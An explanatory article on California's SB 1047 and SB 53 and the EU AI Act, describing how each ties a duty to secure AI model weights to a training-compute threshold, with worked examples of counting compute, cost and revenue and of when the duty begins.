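# Laws that require cybersecurity for AI model weights above a training-compute threshold

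## Why these laws count training compute, and where each one stands

A few AI laws require developers to protect a model's weights from theft if training the model used more than a set amount of computing power. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. California's legislature included this duty in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, is now in force. The European Union's AI Act requires cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both California bills set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

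These laws tie a security duty to training compute, even though the worry is what a stolen model could do, mostly because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. By then, its weights have been open to theft for some time.

### What a thief gets

A language model consists of a long list of numbers and a plan for combining them. For the largest models, the list fills terabytes of storage. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training and helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. EU texts call the same numbers parameters.

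Most of the money spent on developing a model goes into training. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but this is a small piece of information that many employees know and that a thief might infer from the weights.

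Most of a developer's safeguards depend on keeping the weights on its own machines. A company that offers its model over the internet receives each request on those machines, so it can filter what users ask, watch for misuse and close accounts. A copy running on someone else's machines has none of these controls. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* likewise states that people can more easily get round or remove the protections on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, after release. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of such a model.

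Theft is also hard to notice and impossible to undo. An intruder can copy the file without altering the original, as SecurityWeek points out, so the developer may never learn of the loss. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Weights are nonetheless easier to defend than most of what an AI company knows. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to detect, and few uses of a model require anyone to read the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and which an employee can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. A legislature that wants to protect one thing therefore has good reason to choose the weights.

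### Five levels of security

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 study ranks attackers in five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each, written SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand the attackers of that class and of every class below it:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who take whatever opportunity comes up.
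- SL3: crime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly the intelligence services of states.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

SL1 corresponds roughly to an average technology company with widely available security tools. Reaching the higher levels takes much more work because the possible attacks are so varied. RAND lists 38 kinds, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-in, and strong defence against one does little against the others. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond the attackers that SL1 to SL3 are meant to stop, but feasible for those that SL4 or SL5 is meant to stop. A developer moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to prepare for kinds of attack it could previously ignore.

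The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies about how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. They agreed fairly well on the weaker classes but much less on the two strongest. A likely reason is that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public, as many of the national security experts among them said. The upper levels of the scale therefore have the least public evidence behind them, although they matter most for a model of military interest.

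These security measures take time to build. RAND argued in 2024 that adequate security would require investment "starting today", well beyond what developers were on course to make. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the top level of security could take five years of research and development. That figure is a loose guess, but even a fraction of it would exceed the length of a typical training run.

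### A quantity known in advance

The case for strong protection rests on the dangerous abilities a model may have, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers can test for these abilities only once they have a model to test. By the time a test gives a worrying result, the weights have been on the developer's machines for weeks or months. If those machines were poorly defended, someone may already have stolen a copy, and improving security afterwards will not recover it. Testing partly trained versions gives earlier warning, but hardly early enough to redesign a data centre or vet its staff.

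RAND's study mentions a way around this, which is to secure potentially risky models by default if nobody has assessed them yet. A law based on that idea must identify those models before they exist, so it needs a quantity that developers know when they plan the training.

Training compute is such a quantity. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it as the total number of operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has driven. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second, and people often confuse the two. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week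 that comes to

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that speed, about 530,000 such chips would take a week to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 would take roughly a year. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so they need more chips or more time.

A developer can estimate a training run's compute beforehand because it has to reserve the chips, find the electricity and approve the budget. The Commission reasons similarly about the AI Act, saying that training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so providers can know before it ends that their model will meet the threshold. Cost can be calculated from compute and the price of computing time, which is why SB 1047 could add a test in dollars, based on market prices at the start of training. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's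 definitions, it must consider how far developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Heim and Koessler compared compute with the alternatives. They found that tests of a model's abilities and direct estimates of risk track danger better, but are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. The number of users is unknown until release. Compute is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. It also rises with spending, so a threshold spares small firms. But Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk, and conclude that compute alone should generally not determine which protective measures a developer must take. They accept precautions triggered by compute, provided that the developer may drop them if they later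 prove unnecessary.

Weight security fits that allowance unusually well. A developer can relax its defences if tests are reassuring, having wasted some money, but it cannot recover weights stolen before the tests were done. This is the best argument for a compute trigger in this field, and it holds even if compute is a mediocre guide to danger. It supports having protection ready early, but it does not show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold, or that every model above the threshold needs the same level of security.

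Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €2 billion trains a general-purpose model in two stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, takes 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If 20,000 A100 chips did all the work at full speed, the total would pass 10^25 in the third week. Pre-training would end in the seventeenth week, but the total would not pass 10^26 until the twenty-seventh, about two and a half weeks before training ended.

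A developer that planned both stages from the outset would know all this on the first day. A developer that chose the amount of reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-trained model would not, and might cross California's threshold months after the weights were first created. The more of a model's training happens in late, adjustable stages, the less safely one can assume that its training compute is known in advance. Whether the model crosses a threshold also depends heavily on which operations each law counts.

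### Where the three laws stand

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among its sponsors. Its compute threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared in a US executive order the year before. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill targeted catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and that the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any model at the time. Developers of "covered models", those above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place before beginning the initial training, which makes SB 1047 the clearest example of a bill built around the timing problem. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill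 that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Newsom's statement on that veto led to an expert working group, whose report stressed whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices. Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions dropped from the vetoed bill, including the duty to have cybersecurity in place before training. The new law is meant to provide transparency about catastrophic risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The provision on weights applies only to large frontier developers, those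 whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights.

The EU AI Act has a far wider purpose. According to EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service, it sets common rules for trustworthy AI across the single market and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules for AI systems depend on what a system is used for, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models whatever their use. Within that chapter, the Act singles out models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of equal impact. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to catch the most advanced models, and the Commission can change it or designate models below it. Article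 55, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, a passage from the Act's preamble, lists model theft and accidental leakage among the dangers to consider, and securing weights among the remedies.

Those European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On that date it gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed on 3 August that enforcement had started.

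| Law | Status | Threshold | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Reasonable protections before training begins |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; group revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights |
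| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure |

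## How compute and cost are counted

Developers have to estimate how many operations went into a model, either from the chips they used or from the model's size and training data. Neither California text prescribes a method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each approach, and developers can use the same formulas for California's thresholds. It is harder to determine which operations belong in the total, and the three laws differ on this.

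### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer that starts from its chips uses

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training).
- L is the time for which they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak which the chips actually reach.

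If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Take the developer with a yearly turnover of €2 billion, and suppose that it pre-trains its model on 20,000 H100 chips, a newer type than the A100, for 90 days. The European Commission assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. At a utilisation of 40%, pre-training takes

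20,000 × 7,776,000 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Running 20,000 chips for 90 days takes 43.2 million GPU-hours (20,000 × 90 × 24), which comes to about $86 million at an assumed market price of $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning adds 5 × 10^25 operations. At the same utilisation, this takes another 35 million GPU-hours, or 73 days, and costs about $70 million. In total, training uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations and about $157 million of computing time.

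Utilisation is the hardest of these inputs for an outsider to check. Invoices and data sheets show how many chips a developer rented, for how long and of what type, but not what share of their peak performance the chips achieved. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would put the 90 days of pre-training at 7.7 × 10^25 operations. At a little over 65%, pre-training alone would exceed 10^26 operations.

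The second formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token processed twice counts twice. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The model performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, when it makes a prediction (the forward pass), and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20.5 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2.05 × 10^13 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations, the same as pre-training in the example.

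A small model can need more compute than a larger one if it processes more data. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The shortcut suits dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full P would overstate their compute. Their developers have to multiply the operations in one full pass by the number of passes, or calculate compute from the chips used. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using lower-precision arithmetic.

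### SB 1047: operations and dollars

SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. According to the bill's text in AGORA, the developer would have had to reasonably assess this cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would still have used those prices rather than its own costs. Salaries and data would not have counted. A fall in prices during training would not have removed the model from the bill's coverage.

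At $2 per GPU-hour, with the example's chips and utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so any model above the compute threshold is also above the $100 million cost threshold. The cost test would start to exclude models once the price fell below about $1.42 per GPU-hour. At $1, the effective threshold would have been 1.4 × 10^26 operations, the amount $100 million buys. Cheaper computing would have narrowed the bill's reach over time, even though the dollar threshold was to rise only with inflation.

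A separate test applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Here too, the cost threshold would rarely have affected the result, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at the example's rates.

The $10 million figure did more work in the definition of a "covered model derivative". The security duty extended to all derivatives that the developer controlled, and the bill listed what these were:

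- unmodified copies;
- copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning;
- copies combined with other software;
- copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Read literally, the list leaves out a copy that the developer fine-tuned for $5 million, unless the developer also combined it with other software. Such a copy could be worth about as much to a thief as the original. This looks like a drafting error, because nothing in the bill suggests a reason to leave cheaply modified copies unprotected.

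In the example, pre-training uses 6.2 × 10^25 operations and costs $86 million, which leaves the model below both thresholds. Reinforcement learning adds 5 × 10^25 operations, more than the fine-tuning test required. But SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a *covered* model or its derivative, and the pre-trained model is neither. The extra operations can therefore bring the model under the bill only if they count towards the first test, and the bill contains no rule on whether they do.

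If "trained" includes every stage that adjusts the weights, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. But the bill defined a developer as whoever performs the "initial training" and set a separate threshold for later training, which suggests that the first threshold applied to pre-training alone. The broad reading fits the bill's purpose better, because under the narrow one a developer could have avoided the law by moving compute from pre-training into reinforcement learning. The bill was vetoed, so no court will have to decide which reading is correct.

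### SB 53: operations and revenue

SB 53 removes that doubt. Its text, in AGORA, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but specifies that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The example's model therefore counts as a frontier model. If the developer had stopped after pre-training and planned no further training, SB 53 would not have applied.

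SB 1047's successor has no cost test, but its frontier models must be foundation models, meaning they are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 would have covered any AI model above its thresholds, including one that only forecasts the weather.

SB 53 is less clear about computing power used for work that supports training. For example, many developers have one model write text on which they train another. Suppose the training takes 9.5 × 10^25 operations and writing the text takes another 10^25. The sum is above the threshold, but SB 53 mentions only kinds of training and does not settle whether producing the data counts as part of a training run, so a cautious developer would include it.

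The requirement on weights applies only if the developer crosses the 10^26 compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. The developer in the example, with a turnover of €2 billion, is well above the revenue threshold.

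Now suppose a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but has nothing yet to sell trains the same model. Investment is not revenue, so the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not need a frontier AI framework, so SB 53 does not require it to describe or follow any practice for securing its weights. An investment from a large technology company changes this only if the investor gains control of the laboratory. If the laboratory earns almost nothing in 2025, then starts to sell its model and earns $2 billion in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2027.

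The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it is a poor test of who can afford security. A laboratory that can spend $157 million on computing time can also pay for guards and security engineers, and the compute threshold already excludes almost everyone who cannot. The revenue test therefore mostly exempts well-funded new companies from having to protect their weights.

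### The EU's broader count

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute and has no cost or revenue test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, cannot match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence. The example's developer would struggle to do this if it offers the model in the EU, because the total compute from its 20,000 chips passes 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth day of pre-training and ends at eleven times the threshold.

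The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a much lower threshold than the presumption's, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used to train it.

"Cumulative" makes the EU total wider than a count of the operations that adjust the weights. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this rule to the main doubtful cases:

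| Use of computing power | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other work that adjusts the weights | Yes |
| Generating training data that the public cannot access, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
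| Evaluations, and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments from which only the staff learned something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Compute used to produce discarded work counts in some cases but not others. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the whole batch to find those ten. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the entire result, the compute does not count, because nothing from the experiment reaches the model. A failed experiment and a very strict selection can look alike, so whether the compute counts will often depend on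 how the developer organises and records its work.

Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of the total compute. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters that generates ten trillion tokens uses 4 × 10^24 operations, or 40% of the EU threshold. All of these operations count, even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text.

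The most generous exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose that the example's developer has its finished model, with 500 billion parameters, write five trillion tokens of private teaching material. That takes 5 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on this material and five trillion other tokens takes another 3 × 10^24. The small model's total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, so it is not presumed to have systemic risk, even though its parent took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. The total doesn't measure how far the small model inherits its parent's dangerous abilities, and the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

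Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a provider reports 1.1 × 10^26, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU threshold of 10^25, but it straddles California's threshold, and SB 53 has no published margin of error. Close to the EU threshold, a provider might report 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. That model would still be above the threshold, because the tolerance does not raise it.

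The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

The July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appears to be current. It was the only version on the official download page in May 2026. A law firm's July 2026 update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives the guidelines two conflicting dates in 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. A later revision remains possible. The 10^25 threshold has drawn more criticism than the counting rules. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in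 April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Applied to the example, the tests give the following results. Each row assumes that the developer planned no further training.

| Case | Total compute and cost | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 53's requirement on weights | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops after pre-training | 6.2 × 10^25; $86 million | Not covered | Does not apply | Presumed systemic risk |
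| Developer completes reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26; $157 million | Covered only if later training counts | Applies | Presumed systemic risk |
| Laboratory without revenue trains the same model | 1.1 × 10^26; $157 million | Covered only if later training counts | Does not apply | Presumed systemic risk |

### Companies that modify another's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Without this limit, a firm that adjusted a model for its own customer service might have to protect it as a frontier laboratory would. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, a modified model that meets this test is presumed to be one too, and the modifier also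 owes the cybersecurity duty. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

The test is a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a million extra documents requires about ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed figure would have included minor changes to large models while excluding major changes to small ones.

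A company that modifies the example's finished model would become a provider only if it used more than about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, assuming it knows or can estimate the original total. Otherwise, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification that takes 10^25 operations would therefore make the company a provider if the original developer kept its total secret and the company couldn't estimate it, but not if the developer disclosed it. For a model without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^23.

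The two EU thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, and the first company's model was below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could close the gap for a particular model, since it insists on assessing each case individually and can designate models itself.

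California's texts set fixed compute thresholds for those who modify models. Under SB 1047, the fine-tuning threshold would have been 3 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, the original training counts towards a modified model's total, so even a lightly altered copy of a frontier model may be a frontier model. But under the definition in AGORA's text, the person who altered it is not a frontier developer unless they have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A company that used 3.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the example's finished model would have met SB 1047's test if that model was a covered model, but it meets neither the EU's test nor SB 53's.

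A customer can modify a model without holding its weights, by supplying data to the developer's online fine-tuning service while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The European Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model. This makes sense for a security duty, because a customer without access to the weights can do little to protect them.

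## When the duty starts and when it ends

SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before training began. Under SB 53, the duty can begin on the first day of training. In the EU, the start is disputed because it is not settled whether the AI Act covers a model before its developer puts it on the EU market.

Suppose the example's developer plans both stages of training from the outset and runs them without a break on its 20,000 H100 chips. Total training compute passes 10^25 operations on day 15. Pre-training ends on day 90, the total passes 10^26 on day 147, and reinforcement learning ends on day 163. The company then uses the model internally for some months before offering it to customers through an online service. The SB 1047 column below assumes that reinforcement learning counts towards that bill's threshold.

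| Point in time | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Protections must be ready before training | No duty yet | Notice due within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass 10^25 |
| Day 1 | Duty applies | Developer must have a published framework | Lifecycle begins, in the Commission's view |
| Day 15 (10^25) | No change | No change | Model enters the systemic-risk class, unless the research exemption applies |
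| Day 147 (10^26) | No change | Model is a frontier model on any reading | No change |
| Internal use | Duty continues | Duty continues | Some internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
| Online service | Duty continues | Duty continues | Duty applies on any reading |
| Developer publishes the weights | Downloaded copies fall outside the duty | Duty ends | The Code of Practice's security commitment ends |

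### California's two starting points

Only SB 1047 set a deadline for the protection itself. According to the text in AGORA, a developer had to implement cybersecurity protections "before beginning to initially train a covered model", along with a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or offering it to others, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer also had to re-evaluate its protections every year.

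SB 53's definitions determine when the duty starts. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so a developer that has only planned a training run does not qualify. The developer in the example intends from the outset to reach 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it becomes a frontier developer on day 1, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must have a published frontier AI framework that day because the law has no grace period for new developers.

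The definition of a frontier model is less helpful, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that a model on course to pass the threshold already counts, so the framework has to cover its weights from day 1. Taken alone, the words "was trained" would leave the weights outside the framework until day 147, about two weeks before training ends. But nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model if a model became one only near the end. How much protection the weights get on day 1 depends largely on what the developer has written in its framework.

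Neither California text deals clearly with checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. On day 90, the example's developer saves the pre-trained model, which has taken 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and trains a copy further with reinforcement learning. This takes the copy past California's threshold, which the checkpoint never reached. Someone who stole the checkpoint would avoid the $86 million cost of pre-training but would still have to spend about $70 million on reinforcement learning. A literal reading excludes the checkpoint, though a court might treat it as part of the finished model. The EU guidelines avoid this gap because the European Commission does not regard stages of development as separate models.

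### Notice to the Commission

In the EU, a provider may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. Article 52 of the AI Act requires notice within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission advises providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities and may follow smaller experimental runs. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but should monitor the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists.

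The developer in the example would report 1.1 × 10^26. Even a plan to stop after pre-training would exceed the threshold six times over, so the developer could not delay its notice by leaving the reinforcement learning undecided.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show compliance with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires providers that sign the Code to confirm their framework for assessing and limiting systemic risks. They must do so no later than four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before they put the model on the market.

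If the developer in the example finishes its estimate just before training starts and uses all the time allowed, it sends the notice on day 14 and confirms the framework on day 42. By day 42, its chips have performed about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the EU threshold. A signatory's commitment to protect the model still applies during those six weeks, because it covers the model's entire lifecycle.

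The European Commission considers that lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. But the guidelines also start the duties for models with systemic risk when a model meets the conditions for that class, which is day 15 in the example. On a strict reading, a theft on day 5 would fall within the lifecycle but before the duty begins. This matters little in practice, because a five-day-old model is of little use to a thief and nobody can build serious defences in the remaining ten days. Recital 115 calls for cybersecurity along the entire lifecycle, but qualifies this with "if appropriate".

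### Does the Act reach a model in training?

Two articles of the AI Act suggest that it does not apply to models in development, although the Commission assumes in its timeline that it does. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model reaches the market or enters service. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of general-purpose models. Recitals 114 and 115, however, call for measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

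The argument that the duty starts only when a model is placed on the market rests on the wording of the Act's articles. They define a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, so a company that has trained a model but not released it is arguably not yet a provider. The recitals cannot override the articles, and the guidelines do not bind providers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a line of EU judgments for the rule about recitals. This reading also fits the Act's roots in product safety law, which deals with goods that reach users. The Commission would not have to police a model in a Texas data centre that Europeans may never use.

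Some articles of the Act also support applying the duty throughout a model's lifecycle. Article 52 requires a provider to give notice once it learns that a model *will* meet the threshold, which would be odd if the Act did not cover models in training. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its marketing and use. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the Commission recognises in a question-and-answer paper that certain duties of providers relate to the development stage. This reading also fits the purpose of the cybersecurity duty, because a duty that started at release would not protect a model from being stolen earlier.

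The provisions are consistent if the research exemption covers only part of the work before release. Pistillo divides the usual development cycle into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training, and finds it unclear whether the exemption covers all three. If it covers only experimentation and planning, it ends where the Commission's lifecycle starts. One could also argue that the exemption protects the freedom to do research, and that a duty to guard the results does not restrict that freedom. The word "any" weakens both arguments. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity", and an $86 million pre-training run is hard to describe as anything other than development.

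Suppose someone steals the weights in the example on day 100, ten days into reinforcement learning, and the developer's defences were plainly inadequate. The developer has breached the Act if the duty covers the model's whole lifecycle, but not if the duty starts only when the model goes on the market, months after the theft. A compromise would make the developer answerable for the training period once it puts the model on the market. That would cover many thefts but could miss the worst, because a developer might cancel the release of a stolen model and so never become a provider.

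Requiring protection throughout a model's lifecycle serves the Act's purpose better, but starting the duty when the model is placed on the market is closer to the words of the exemption, and a court could well prefer that reading. Pistillo's chapter is part of the *Cambridge Commentary*, a scholarly guide to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, acknowledged in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Until the Court of Justice settles the question, providers have a practical reason to follow the Commission's reading, because the Commission enforces the Act.

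### Months of internal use

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release. If the EU duty starts only when a model is placed on the market, it covers the weights during those months only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

The European Commission's guidelines count internal use if outside customers could not get a product or service without it, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For instance, a model that screens job applicants affects their rights, while one that tidies up meeting minutes probably meets neither condition.

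Pistillo argues for a wider rule. Developers usually connect a model to tools, data and an interface, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU. A coding assistant that staff use in the developer's Paris office would therefore bring the underlying model under the Act. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls part of this recital a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction".

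This argument has weak points. The same recital exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights, although the next sentence says that the obligations for models with systemic risk always apply. The argument also depends on the line between a model and a system, which *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) calls legally uncertain. Finally, it requires a link to the EU. If the developer's staff all work in California and nobody in Europe uses the system, the model may remain outside the Act until release.

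Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's reading, this exemption could cover a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour in controlled conditions. It would not cover a general-purpose model that helps the company build its next product.

SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty. As Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out, the California law expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Its provision on unreleased weights applies whether or not the developer's staff use the model.

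### How the duty ends

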